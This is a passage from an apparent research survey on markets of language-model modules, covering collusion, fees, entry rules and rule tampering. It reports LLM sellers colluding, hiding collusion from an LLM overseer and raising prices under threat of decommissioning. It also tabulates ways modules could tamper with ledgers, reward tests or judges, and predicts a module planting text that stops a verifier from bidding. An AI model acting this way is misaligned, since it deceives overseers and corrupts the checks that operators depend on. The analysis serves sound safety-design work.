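They then prove that all members of a coalition will eventually go broke if every group of members that might survive loses money to outsiders on average. It is not enough for the whole coalition to lose money. Suppose P and Q together gain 10 an episode from outsiders, while their partner R loses 15, so the three together lose 5 an episode. After R goes broke, P and Q still gain 10 an episode and can continue indefinitely. The proof therefore removes one member at a time and requires the remaining members to be losing money at every stage.

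The result applies to coalitions that overspend. If members overbid to keep outsiders from acting, or pass a task back and forth at high prices without earning a reward, no arrangement of internal payments can stop the coalition from running out of money. This may take a long time, however. A coalition that starts with 1,000 and loses 5 per episode lasts 200 episodes, twice the number of training problems Qi and colleagues used on MATH.

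The ring of X and Y differs because it pays too little. It takes in 80 from outside and pays U 10, so it gains 70 an episode and the proof does not apply. Under competition the same pair would gain 5. Since the pair profits either way, bankruptcy cannot distinguish a useful pair of modules from one that underpays its suppliers. Selection by wealth makes matters worse, because colluding makes the ring richer. Qi and colleagues concede that a cartel may persist, or even become a monopoly, if it does not lose money to outsiders.

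These results come from a proof, and no market with colluding modules was run to test them. The proof also assumes that average gains and losses stay stable over time. A coalition that changes its behaviour as its balance falls could recover before it runs out of money.

### Evidence from separate trading agents

Experiments on collusion have mostly used separate agents that trade for their own benefit. Internal markets differ because one operator owns all the traders and wants them to complete a task together. The experiments still show how readily language models and learning programs stop competing.

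*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which five language-model sellers and five language-model buyers traded a metal for 30 rounds. In a double auction, sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In the basic version, all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and could send one another a message each round. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to fix prices.

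| Condition | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure to keep margins high | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

When sellers could communicate, their asking prices became more alike, and another language model rated their written reasoning as showing more intention to coordinate. The effect on trade prices is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals with and without messages overlap, and $90.52 is barely above the competitive price.

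The overseer was a language model that read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. After giving the highest score, it permanently limited all messages to five characters. Prices fell, although some sellers kept signalling with single characters, such as a downward arrow that could mean "lower your price". One seller planned a message that would appear open to sharing information without signalling price fixing, so oversight could reduce collusion while also leading sellers to disguise it.

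Pressure from management affected prices more than oversight did. In the pressure condition, the chief executive told sellers that management was scoring their average price and would decommission them if their margins were poor. Prices rose to about $96, and adding the overseer made almost no difference. Some of this rise may not be collusion, since a seller threatened with shutdown for low prices has its own reason to hold out for higher ones. The result is still a warning for internal markets, where every module faces deletion if it runs out of money.

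Agrawal and colleagues also found that sellers that colluded more often earned less. A lot always cost $80, so if they charged more and still earned less, they must have sold fewer lots. This evidence is also weak, because profits varied widely between sessions. Even if the finding is right, it should give the designer of an internal market little reassurance. A seller that demands too much may find no buyer, but a seller that has to accept the highest bid will sell the turn to a ring of buyers like X and Y every time.

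The experiment also provides evidence about clones, because some sessions mixed GPT-4.1 sellers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers. If being the same model made collusion easier, both single-model groups should have achieved higher prices than the mixed group. The average price was $91.44 with only GPT-4.1, $88.63 with only Claude, and $89.37 with the mixture. The mixed group's price fell between the other two, as it would if each model had its own way of pricing. This does not support the idea that clones collude more easily, but sellers on the same model are not exact clones, and both models are now well behind the best available.

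### Learning bidders in second-price auctions

Ng and colleagues' experiment is closer to the ring because its colluders were buyers in second-price auctions. Two simulated oil refineries bid for 15,000 pollution permits, sold in five lots of 3,000. When each refinery always bid what the next lot was worth to it, the two paid an average of about $750 a permit. Ng and colleagues then replaced these honest bidders with programs that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, and their only input was how many permits the two refineries held.

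| What each program was rewarded for | Average permit price |
|---|---|
| The two refineries' joint profit | $0 |
| Its own profit | about $100 |
| Its own profit, minus the other's | about $550 |

The price of zero is the clearest collusion but also the least surprising, because two programs rewarded for joint profit have no reason to bid against each other. It is more worrying that programs rewarded only for their own profit still brought the price down from about $750 to $100. Each earned about $9 million, and together they earned more than 90% of the $19.5 million that the pair earned with a joint goal.

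This was possible because the auctions were sequential. A refinery that wins one lot needs the next one less, so bidding low now can leave it with a cheaper lot later. Honest bidding is best only for a buyer that ignores later auctions, and Q-learning takes them into account. Whether this counts as collusion depends partly on the definition, but an upstream module that depended on the price would suffer either way. The experiment is small, with two bidders and the same random seed for every condition, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

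### Short-sighted learners and planners

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) explain why some learning programs collude and others do not. They start from a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs usually raised their prices, capturing about 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned. When Nisan and Zerah ran two other standard learning methods in the same market, prices settled at the competitive level.

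A learner is "domination-avoiding" if it almost stops taking any action that some single alternative would have strictly out-earned in nearly every past round. Many common learning methods meet this definition. Nisan and Zerah prove that when two such learners compete on price in a standard model with two sellers, nearly all their prices end up close to the competitive one, even if the learners remember past prices. The result does not apply to Q-learning, because Q-learning also takes an action's later effects into account. It can learn that undercutting a rival today starts a price war, and so accept less profit now to earn more later.

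The theorem concerns sellers that set prices, and it does not protect the second-price auction in the ring example. While X bids 80, Y earns nothing whether it stays out or bids 75, so a domination-avoiding Y may stay out forever. Under the first-price rule, with X bidding 11, a bid of 12 would earn Y 63 every time. A domination-avoiding Y would soon start to bid, and the ring would break up. So the first-price rule again looks safer, at least for modules that consider only immediate profit.

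Nisan and Zerah regard foresight as the main limit of their result and expect that sufficiently clever agents could collude. This matters for a market of language models, which can take later episodes into account if their prompts or records mention them. An operator could withhold that information or clear the modules' memories between episodes. But modules may need their records to improve at the task, and preventing them from looking ahead loses some of the benefit of using language models.

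Other researchers doubt that learned collusion is robust. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes experiments in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they tried random actions often enough. In other experiments, collusion depended on details of the algorithm, or broke down when the experimenters moved the programs to a market they had not trained in. The review also finds little evidence that businesses commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

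These results suggest some easy precautions for an internal market, such as forcing occasional random bids or regularly changing which modules compete with one another. Both should disrupt habits that two modules have learned together. They may do less against language models, which can propose an agreement outright. In the double auction, sellers that could send messages began by openly discussing their pricing plans, even though they had never trained together.

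## Charging for resources and keeping entry open

Competition can fail without collusion among bidders. A single module can hoard a resource that others could use better, or hold a monopoly if no other module can supply a step that the task requires. Operators have four main safeguards: they charge modules for staying in the market, delete those that cannot pay, guarantee newcomers a trial, and replace modules that fail. Each also harms some useful modules.

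### Why idle modules have to pay

In *Economy of Minds*, modules can block new ones from entering the market just by remaining idle. The program caps the number of modules and creates no more while the market is full. A module that never bids spends nothing, so without a holding fee it could stay forever, and enough idle modules would fill every place. They would also waste computing time on their wake-up checks.

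Qi and colleagues prove that the holding fee eventually removes any module that stops winning turns, however rich it is. In one run where their market designed hardware accelerator mappings, both descendants of a "historian", a module that summarises earlier attempts, earned too little to cover the fee and went bankrupt. They do not report a run without the fee, so it is unclear how many idle modules would otherwise have accumulated.

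A flat fee is slow to remove wealthy modules. If the fee is 1 per task, a module with a balance of 5,000 can stay for 5,000 tasks after it stops being useful. A charge of 1% of wealth per task would halve that balance in 69 tasks but never reduce it to zero. An operator could combine the two, but this would take the most from the modules that have earned the most.

Modules can also hoard turns. In the science market, a rule prevented modules with the same role from taking consecutive turns. The market for moving data between cloud regions had no such rule, and in one episode "implementers", which edit the code, won six turns in a row. The published sequence gives only their roles, so it is unclear whether one module took all six turns or whether any were wasted. Qi and colleagues did not measure hoarding directly.

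### The specialist that is rarely needed

A fee that clears out idle modules also removes specialists that are waiting for the right task. Suppose the fee is 1 per task, whether or not a module acts, and a specialist makes a profit of 30 before fees each time it acts. It breaks even if it acts once in 30 tasks. If it acts less often, it will eventually go broke, even if no other module can do its work.

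Specialists above that line are also at risk, because the tasks that need them may arrive late. The table covers the case where these tasks arrive at random and the specialist starts with 100.

| Needed on average | Average gain over 100 tasks | Chance of eventual bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 tasks | 200 | less than 0.01% |
| Once in 20 tasks | 50 | 5% |
| Once in 25 tasks | 20 | 27% |
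| Once in 30 tasks | 0 | 100% |
| Once in 40 tasks | −25 | 100% |

More starting wealth helps rarely needed specialists survive. A specialist needed once in 25 tasks has only a 7% chance of going broke if it starts with 200. But that endowment also keeps useless newcomers in the market twice as long.

The tenfold fee that Qi and colleagues tried on MATH reduced mean accuracy by about two points, but this is weak evidence of how fees affect rare specialists. MATH problems probably require planning, execution and checking most of the time, so this market had few rare specialists to lose. A better test would include a kind of problem that appears once in 50 tasks and requires a tool that only one module has.

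### Letting demand set the fee

A fixed fee removes the rare specialist even when the market has room for it. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), the third of the agoric papers, proposed a charge for computer storage that depends on who else wants the space. Programs bid for blocks of memory, and the winners all pay the highest losing bid.

The same rule could set the price of places in an internal market. Suppose five modules bid 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2 per task for three places. The top three stay and each pay 4, the highest losing bid. If only three modules bid, the price is zero and the specialist can wait for free. The charge therefore discourages hoarding only when there are more bidders than places. However, newcomers endowed by the house could bid up the price with money they have not earned.

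When space is scarce, a specialized program that is rarely used needs income beyond what it earns by running. Drexler and Miller give the example of a program that contains plans for coping with an asteroid impact. It may never run, but other programs may still benefit from having it on hand. In their design, these clients pay it a retainer, a regular fee for staying available.

Suppose a specialist is needed once in 60 tasks. In that time it owes 60 in holding fees and earns 30, so three clients could cover the shortfall by each paying a retainer of 10. But any one of them would do better to stop paying if the others made up the difference. *Incentive Engineering* solves this with a surcharge on each use, which is shared among the clients in proportion to the retainers they paid. With a surcharge of 30, a client that paid 10 gets 10 back when any module uses the specialist, while a module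 that paid no retainer still has to pay the surcharge to use it.

The arrangement depends on estimates of future use. Clients forfeit their retainers if they never need the specialist, and they may lose a useful module if they underestimate how often they will need it. Drexler and Miller also point out that a program could misreport its earnings and keep the surcharges. An internal market can prevent this by recording every use in its ledger.

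No experiment supported these proposed storage rules. According to the paper's conclusion, reproduced in Infominer's *The Agoric Papers*, some of the algorithms take much more resources to run than ordinary methods, and the code for one of them, an emergency procedure for finding a client willing to pay, had never been run.

For modules made of prompts, an archive may be simpler. Drexler and Miller observe that many faults in their scheme become unimportant if a program that cannot pay moves to cheaper storage instead of being destroyed. A prompt is short text, so storing it costs almost nothing, but checking whether each module should act is expensive. An operator could run those checks on archived modules only when no active module is eligible to bid or when an attempt has failed.

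### When one bankruptcy causes another

The holding fee is effective because modules that cannot pay it go bankrupt, but bankruptcy can also remove useful modules that were merely unlucky. It can also spread to a supplier whose only buyer has failed.

Qi and colleagues' replay rule could make this happen within a single task. Suppose that, in the opening example, module A has 100, B has 45 and C has 70. C pays 80 for the last turn, gets the answer wrong and ends with −10. The program deletes C, restores the other balances and runs the task again. This time B pays 50 for its turn and no module buys its work, so B ends with −5 and the program deletes it too. On the third attempt, A pays 20 to the house, finds no buyer and survives with 80.

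One wrong answer has removed two modules, although B's calculation may have been correct. This follows from the published procedure, but Qi and colleagues do not report a case of it. The program creates replacements only after it finishes replaying the task. An operator could prevent the chain of failures by replacing C before the second attempt, or by suspending bankruptcies when a needed role has no remaining module.

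### A trial for every newcomer

*Economy of Minds* guarantees each newcomer one trial. This rule protects entry better than an open auction would, because an incumbent with a fixed bid cannot raise it to keep the newcomer out.

The drawback is that bad newcomers also win. If one task in five goes to a newcomer on trial, and three in four newcomers spoil the task, the market loses 15% of its attempts. Kwee and colleagues suspected that a similar rule was the cause when the creation of new agents slowed their version of Hayek. An operator can reduce this loss by running trials on practice tasks, but then a newcomer's first earnings depend on how well those tasks resemble the real ones.

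The guarantee also has two gaps. First, it begins only when the newcomer becomes eligible, while the holding fee begins at once. With an endowment of 100 and a fee of 1 per task, a specialist needed on average once in 100 tasks has a 37% chance of going broke before it acts. Second, two newcomers may become eligible on the same turn. Both bid just above the established modules, but only one can win. The loser's bid is then fixed, so it may have to wait until the winner fails or is ineligible.

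*Incentive Engineering* proposes an auction for processor time that guarantees even low bidders an eventual turn. Without that guarantee, a program that bids too little never runs, so it never gets the chance to raise its bid. The auctioneer therefore raises the bids of waiting programs automatically and caps every opening bid. Suppose the cap is 50 and the fastest-rising bids go up by 5 each time the processor becomes free. A bid that starts at zero and rises at that rate reaches 50 after ten rounds. No later arrival can then get ahead of it, so it waits only for the higher bids already in the queue.

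In an internal market, raising a module's bid the longer it waits would give newcomers a turn without putting them ahead of every incumbent. But the bid would no longer be an estimate of what the turn is worth. A module that has waited 20 rounds might pay its supplier 100 for useless work, and the supplier would receive credit it did not earn. The rule suits processor time better, because one slice of time on a machine is much like another.

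### Replacing failed modules

When a module goes bankrupt, Qi and colleagues' program randomly chooses whether to vary the richest module's prompt, rewrite the failed module's prompt or leave the place empty. It also adds modules at regular intervals by varying the richest module's prompt or rewriting the poorest's. If the population falls below a minimum, the program refills it with variations on the original prompts.

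Copying the richest module spreads what works, but it can also reduce variety. If the market's only web searcher fails and the program replaces it with a second calculator, the market loses a skill. Rewriting the failed prompt instead keeps the role in the market. This may partly explain why accuracy on the financial benchmark fell so far when Qi and colleagues removed the rewritten modules. The program keeps the original prompts as a small archive, but it returns to them only when the total population is too low, and the market can lose a role without its population falling that far.

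The program will also copy a module that is rich only because it has no competitors. Copying could make the problem worse if it only enlarged the module's family, but it could also help, because a copy with its own balance is a potential competitor.

### The only module that can finish

Suppose one module, F, is the only one that can turn a nearly complete task into an answer. The environment pays 100 for a correct answer. F bids 10 for the last turn, collects 100 and keeps 90. The module that prepared the task receives only 10, so it loses money if it paid more than 10 for its own turn.

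F can do this without any strategy, because in *Economy of Minds* a newcomer with no rivals keeps its entry bid of almost zero. The table shows what happens to a supplier that paid 50 for its turn as F faces better competitors.

| Competition for the last turn | Price | Finisher keeps | Supplier gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | −40 |
| A rival that answers correctly half the time | about 50 | about 50 | about 0 |
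| A rival that answers correctly 70% of the time | about 70 | about 30 | about 20 |
| An equally good rival | about 100 | about 0 | about 50 |

These prices assume that F always answers correctly and that the finishers choose their own bids, so each can bid up to what it expects to earn. Even an adequate rival raises the price a lot, because F has to outbid it. The price approaches 100 only if the rival is nearly as good as F and the two do not collude.

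With fixed bids, rivals may arrive too late to save the supplier from bankruptcy. With an entry margin of 1, it takes 40 new finishers to raise the price from 10 to 50. If the supplier starts with 100 and a new finisher arrives after every task, the supplier loses 40, then 39, then 38, and goes bankrupt on the third task. A larger margin would help when the last bid is far below the reward that usually follows it, but too large a margin would make the newcomer overpay.

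Qi and colleagues' theorem about surviving bids assumes that good rivals can still arrive, so it does not cover a monopoly that lasts because the language model cannot write another prompt that does the job. A monopolist that plans ahead might also pay its suppliers just enough to keep them solvent, as a far-sighted bidding ring would.

The operator can create such a monopoly by accident. In the science market, only modules in the answering role could end the task, and in the cloud market, only "finalizers" could bid near the end. These restrictions stop other modules from submitting unfinished work, but they also leave fewer buyers for the last turn. The family of answering modules grew during the science run, so competition probably increased, though Qi and colleagues do not report what the last turns sold for. If finishing requires no judgement, the operator can remove the bottleneck by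 having ordinary software submit the work and pay whichever module acted last.

### A generalist among specialists

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist module would take over the market. On their financial benchmark, each ordinary module had one of four tools, for searching company filings, searching the web, reading web pages or retrieving stored information. They added a generalist with all four.

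The generalist's family grew briefly around the 11th and 12th of the 30 training tasks, then shrank to a single module and stayed there. The families of filing searchers and web searchers each grew to roughly five to eight modules. The generalist did not displace the specialists, despite its broad access to tools.

According to Qi and colleagues, the specialists won because their prompts became more precise. The filing searchers learned to check the company, type of filing and financial year, and to distinguish a company's total from the figure for one division. The generalist's prompt filled up with broad advice about breaking down questions, covering every period and checking results. They argue that this advice made the generalist consistently careful but not exceptional at any task.

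Qi and colleagues support this explanation by comparing prompts, but the prompts overlap. Both the generalist and the web searchers learned to trace figures to their sources and compare sources. The researchers did not test whether the generalist would do better with a specialist's instructions.

The fixed bids may also have put the generalist at a disadvantage. Suppose a generalist can earn 80 from a filing search and 40 from a web search, and bids 60 for both. A filing specialist that would earn 75 bids 70 and wins all the filing searches. A web specialist that would earn 35 bids 30 and is outbid. The generalist therefore gets only the web searches and loses 20 on each, although it is better than both specialists at their own jobs. If it could bid separately, it could win both kinds of search at a profit. This explanation is untested too, but if it is right, the result might not hold under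 a different bidding rule.

The test also provides little evidence about the kind of monopoly in the finishing example. Other modules already had each of the generalist's tools, so it was never the only supplier of anything. The generalist may not have been especially strong either, since a single agent with every tool scored below the market's average on this benchmark. The number of modules in a family is also a poor measure of control, because one module can win most of the turns. Qi and colleagues report that specialists won often, but give no shares of turns or income.

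The result comes from one benchmark, and no module was trying to exclude its rivals. In a harder test, experimenters would give one module a tool that every task needs, let it choose its bids, and record prices and bankruptcies among its suppliers. They could then add a second module with the same tool and measure how much prices rise.

### Markets for computer time

Researchers have more experience with markets that allocate processor time among separate programs. Hoarding is an obvious risk, since users gain from having more of the machine even when others need it more. Many systems divide a processor according to numerical weights. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out that users who choose their own weights will always ask for the highest one, and that having an administrator set them is slow and error-prone. If users have to pay from a limited budget, asking for more uses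 up more of that budget.

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a working market of this kind. It sold time on idle office workstations, usually a minute at a time, through second-price auctions. Programs received a steady income and could divide it among their subtasks, but could not create money. A running task could keep its machine as long as it paid the going price for each new period. The price was zero if there were no other bids.

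This rule is a strong safeguard against hoarding, because holding a machine costs as much as the best rival would pay for it. In Hayek, owners pay themselves, which let the do-nothing module D block two whole episodes with a balance of 200. If D had to pay its rival's bid of 60 to the house or its supplier for every turn, it could block only three turns. However, a useful module that needs several turns in a row would also have to pay for each one, leaving less for its suppliers.

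Waldspurger and colleagues measured whether each program received machine time in proportion to its funding. The table compares machine time and funding for the best-funded of three programs.

| Market | Share of funding | Share of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 36 simulated machines | 62.5% | 68.1% |
| 64 simulated machines | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Six machines, with the program arriving late | 70% | about 60% |

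The best-funded program received somewhat more than its share in the first market and less in the last, but it did not take over any market. This is evidence about concentration among programs that followed simple bidding rules. None of the programs bought time just to deny it to others, and Waldspurger and colleagues did not measure hoarding or try to protect the system from users who forged currency or cheated.

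Spawn had a built-in form of collusion. A program could mark other tasks as "friendly", and the auction ignored their bids when it set the price. This sensibly kept two parts of the same simulation from driving up each other's costs. In an internal market, the same option would let buyers agree not to compete and underpay their supplier, as in the ring of X and Y.

The auctions themselves caused problems. Spawn lost about 10% of its computing capacity to overhead, mostly from keeping logs and loading programs, and 7.6% when it sold time in two-minute periods. Longer periods reduce overhead but let each buyer hold a machine for longer. Prices could also swing widely. In one repeated auction among three bidders with steady incomes of $1, $2 and $3 per round, the price averaged $6 but ranged from $3 to $8.

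Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that dropping the auctions and dividing the processor directly in proportion to each program's funding might be better. This gives the same average shares without the price swings. Proportional division would be less useful for choosing which module acts next, because a turn usually has to go to one module, and funding does not show which one suits the current state of the task.

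Such markets were slow to appear. Miller and Drexler argued in 1988 that programmers had no pressing need for them, because better programming tools let small groups of people who trusted one another build larger systems without a market. That explanation also applies to many internal markets, since one operator usually owns every module and can assign the work directly.

A market may be easier to justify for decisions that happen less often. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google in which users bid for long-term quotas of computing resources rather than for each moment of processor time. An internal market could auction memory or places in the population every 50 tasks and use a rule that takes less computation to choose which module acts. Each module would keep what it bought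 until the next auction, so the operator would need to let it resell what it did not use.

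## Keeping modules from rewriting the rules

Auctions, fees and trials for newcomers protect a market only while its modules have to obey them. A module that could edit the ledger would not need to earn anything, and one that controlled the reward measure could collect the full reward for wrong answers. A module that could change the rules could lower the holding fee to stay in the market while idle, or tighten the entry rule to keep out competitors. The right to judge other modules may be worth even more, because a judge can steer currency towards its allies or demand payment for a good verdict.

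A module can gain by breaking a rule, which in software means getting around the code that enforces it. It can also exploit the rule as written by doing something the code permits but the designer did not foresee, or get the rule changed and then obey the new version. The examples in the table are invented.

| Target | Breaking the rule | Exploiting it as written | Getting it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
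| Ledger | Editing its own balance | Selling to an ally that cannot pay and will be deleted | Having its debts written off |
| Reward measure | Altering the file that holds the correct answers | Submitting work that passes the test but does not solve the task | Having an easier test adopted |
| Holding fee | Removing its name from the list of payers | Combining two roles in one module to pay one fee | Winning an exemption for its role |
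| Entry rule | Disabling the program that creates rivals | Producing children for their endowments | Having the market closed to newcomers |
| Right to judge | Forging a judge's verdict | Flattering a judge whose preferences it knows | Having an ally appointed as judge |

H59 in Eurisko exploited the program's rules, which did not stop a heuristic from adding its name to a list of discoverers. Modules in Hayek also exploited the rules when they survived on money created by a bug. Secure code would not have helped in either case, because a secure program still enforces badly written rules. If modules can influence the rules, careful drafting is not enough either.

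An operator may need to guard against its own modules, because selection can produce opportunists that nobody intended when programs survive by success in the market. The organisation theorist Thomas Malone argued that programmers could build market participants that do not take advantage of one another. Miller and Drexler reply in *Markets and Computation* that this may be true of software that one team writes and that does not evolve. The modules of Hayek and *Economy of Minds* do evolve, and their survival depends on market success.

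### How encapsulation prevents theft

Miller and Drexler protect against rule-breaking with encapsulation, which prevents a module from reading or altering another's contents except through calls that the other accepts. They combine it with capability security, which controls which modules can make those calls. A module can gain access to another part of the system only if its creator built it with that access, a part that already has the access passes it on, or the module created the other part itself.

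Suppose the market program gives each new module one call for bidding and one for reading its own balance. Only the auctioneer can move money in the ledger. A module then cannot take another's currency, because it cannot send messages to the ledger. The protection fails if the auctioneer passes its access to a module, so the designer has to check a few programs, including the auctioneer, very carefully but can let the rest evolve.

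According to *Comparative Ecology*, programs in an encapsulated market could "no more steal than human entities can travel faster than light". Miller and Drexler add that such a market needs no police with special powers, so it avoids the problem of who will watch the watchers.

Miller and Drexler's case is strongest when the whole market runs on one machine. They knew of no secure way to transfer currency between machines whose owners do not trust one another, unless both sides trust another machine to act as a bank. An operator that rents language models from several companies can avoid this problem by keeping the ledger on its own machine.

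### The limits of encapsulation

Encapsulation restricts only the programs that run inside it. A programmer can write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and make it enforce strict rules on them. But *Markets and Computation* explains that code running outside the interpreter can ignore those rules and interfere with anything inside. Security depends on what programs cannot do, and adding an interpreter on top of an insecure system does not restrict what the system underneath can do.

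Keeping modules from rewriting the rules matters when they can run commands or edit files. In the cloud market that Qi and colleagues built, modules repeatedly rewrote a program to reduce the cost of moving data. The operator of such a market has to run the rewritten program where it cannot reach the ledger or the code that calculates the cost. Otherwise, a single line of the program could change a balance or report a cost of zero, and the auction's rules would not prevent it. Miller and Drexler also note that full encapsulation requires hardware that resists physical attack, though this matters less when the operator owns the machines.

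Miller and Drexler compare tampering with a program's contents to brain surgery, which would defeat even a sceptical program's defences. Encapsulation can keep a module's prompt safe from editing. But a language model reads its prompt together with the shared work, and it may treat a sentence in that work as an instruction. In *Economy of Minds*, the wake-up check reads the current state of the task, so a module could write "the answer is complete and needs no verifier" into its work, and a verifier's check might return no. The module would then have kept a competitor out of the auction using only text it is allowed to write. This attack is a prediction. Qi and colleagues do not report a case of it.

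### Four problems that need judgement

Miller and Drexler list four problems that remain even if theft is impossible: fraud, economy-wide swings, monopoly and public goods. A simple rule can block theft because a program can recognise an unauthorised transfer without knowing what the money is for. The other problems depend on what modules promised, what they could have done instead, or who benefited.

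Fraud means taking payment for something and not delivering it. To eliminate it, an official would have to understand every promise in the market and know what would count as keeping each one. In 1988 that seemed infeasible, because each pair of programs might communicate in its own private code. Modules built on language models mostly write in ordinary language, so another language model can now read their promises. That model must still decide whether the promises were kept, and modules can try to mislead it as they can any other judge.

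One anti-fraud rule needs no such judgement. The market can stop a module from using another's name, which lets buyers rely on a seller's record. Records of good work are more useful than records of bad work, because a module with a bad record can return under a new name if new names are easy to get. A newcomer without a record can post a bond, money that it forfeits if its work proves bad.

Suppose buyers pay an extra 10 for a calculation that some module has checked, and the checker forfeits a bond of 40 to the house if the final answer is wrong. A careful checker whose approved calculations lead to correct answers 95% of the time forfeits 2 per task on average and keeps 8. If a module approves everything without looking and the final answers are right 60% of the time, it forfeits 16 on average and ends up 6 worse off. The bond makes this fraud unprofitable without anybody having to read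 the checker's report. But it also punishes a careful checker when a later module spoils the answer, and it works only if the operator can tell whether answers are correct.

The operator of an internal market has the complete ledger, so it can easily see swings in the whole economy, such as a general fall in prices and activity. Deciding how to respond is more difficult. If bids fall by half, the tasks may have become harder, which would make the lower bids accurate, or useful modules may have gone bankrupt for lack of currency. Adding currency is the right response only in the second case.

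Preventing monopoly requires deciding which modules are in the same line of business and which of their practices restrict competition. A module that declines to bid may be unable to do the work, or it may be keeping an agreement with a rival. Miller and Drexler thought argument alone could not settle how serious monopoly and economic swings would be in computers. They suggested building markets with no special protection against either and observing what happened.

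### Work that benefits everyone

A public good benefits modules whether or not they pay for it. Suppose an index of reliable sources would cost 30 to produce and save each of ten modules 5. If each module paid 3, each would gain 2. But a module that doesn't pay can still use the index if the others pay for it. If enough modules withhold payment for this reason, no module produces the index.

The obvious solution is a compulsory levy, which raises the question of who may impose one. Miller and Drexler borrow a principle from the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who holds that anyone who loses something to a public scheme must receive benefits worth at least as much. If one of the ten modules saves only 1 from the index, a levy of 3 leaves it 2 worse off, so it must receive 2 in compensation. The other nine gain 18 between them and can cover this. If the gains could not cover the losses, the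 index would not have been worth producing.

Applying the principle requires estimating how much each module benefits, and every module has a reason to understate its own benefit. Miller and Drexler concluded that rules for making such estimates would be too complex to build into a market permanently, so the rules would have to evolve.

In a market with one owner, the house can pay for the index from its fees. This avoids refusals to pay, but the operator must still judge whether the index is worth 30. The problem may also be small. Miller and Drexler wrote that nobody had yet proposed a strong example of a public good in a computational market, and that many apparent public goods could become services that users pay for.

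### Votes and exits

If rules have to evolve, there must be a way to choose between them. Human societies often vote, but Miller and Drexler warn that "one object, one vote" would immediately produce vast numbers of useless voting objects.

Suppose a market has 20 modules, five of them idle, and the idle ones propose dividing every reward equally among all modules. The other 15 vote against it. If the five can create 11 children between them, the proposal passes by 16 votes to 15. With a reward of 100 per task, the idle modules and their children then collect about 52 without doing any work. In a market where the house endows newcomers, the children would cost their parents nothing. Even if the parents had to provide the endowments, that money would stay in the family, which would lose only the children's holding fees.

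Giving votes in proportion to wealth would remove this incentive, because dividing money among children would not add votes. But it would give the most influence to rich modules, including a bidding ring that became rich by underpaying its suppliers. The ring could then vote against any rule that threatened it.

Miller and Drexler's alternative is to let modules leave. Several sets of rules would operate side by side, anybody could copy or modify one, and each module would choose where to trade. A rule set would succeed by attracting modules, so one that drove useful modules away would shrink. They point to competing stock exchanges, companies and nations as rough human parallels. They did not test the idea, and said that if it failed, the market's simple basic rules would be the better choice.

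Rules that attract modules do not necessarily produce good results. A market without a holding fee would attract every idle module. Competition between rule sets would correct this only if useful modules moved away from the idle ones and took the external reward with them. Splitting the population also reduces competition within each market. If 14 modules divide evenly between two markets, each has seven, and a role that had two competitors may have only one module in each market. An operator could instead rank the rule sets by how well they perform on the task with the same amount of computation. That would protect the results better, but it would put the operator back in charge of the rules.

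### The cost of competing for a favourable rule

Modules that can influence the rules may waste resources trying to do so, no matter which of them succeeds. The economist Gordon Tullock made this point about human economies in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008). Studies at the time had found that monopolies and tariffs did surprisingly little harm. Tullock argued that the studies left out the effort people put into obtaining such privileges and resisting them.

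His later model treats this as a contest. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, distinguishes contests from trade as situations in which people fight over property rights, for instance by hiring lawyers or bribing judges. In an internal market, the prize might be the power to set the entry rule, worth *R* to the module that obtains it. Each of *n* modules spends some amount on the contest, and its chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If one module spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, its expected gain is

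*R* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*

The module should keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected prize, which happens when

*RY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1

If all the modules are alike, they spend the same amount, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Substituting this gives

*x* = *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

With five modules and a prize of 100, each spends 100 × 4/25 = 16, and together they use up 80. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning the prize, so its average net gain is 20 − 16 = 4.

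| Contestants | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 95 | 0.25 |

Tullock argued in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2008) that contestants will not necessarily use up the entire value of the prize, although many economists had assumed they would. In the table, contestants come close to doing so only when there are many of them.

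*The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* assumes that all players know the value of the prize, choose their spending at the same time and care only about their average gain. The formula above also assumes that they are equally effective, value the prize equally and never get their spending back. Modules shaped by selection do not work out an equilibrium, so the figure of 80 is a benchmark for what they might waste rather than a forecast.

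The number of contestants may not stay fixed either. *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking* points out that if an authority limits how many may compete, people will try to influence that limit as well. If an internal market had such a limit, modules competing to control a rule would also compete over who may take part.

Forming a coalition pays off only if it includes at least four of the five modules. If two act as one, there are effectively four contestants, and the pair expects to gain 6.25 in total, compared with 8 if its members competed separately. A coalition of three also does slightly worse than its members would alone, but a coalition of four expects 25 instead of 16. If all five agree, they can share the prize and spend almost nothing, which removes the waste but leaves a cartel in control of the entry rule.

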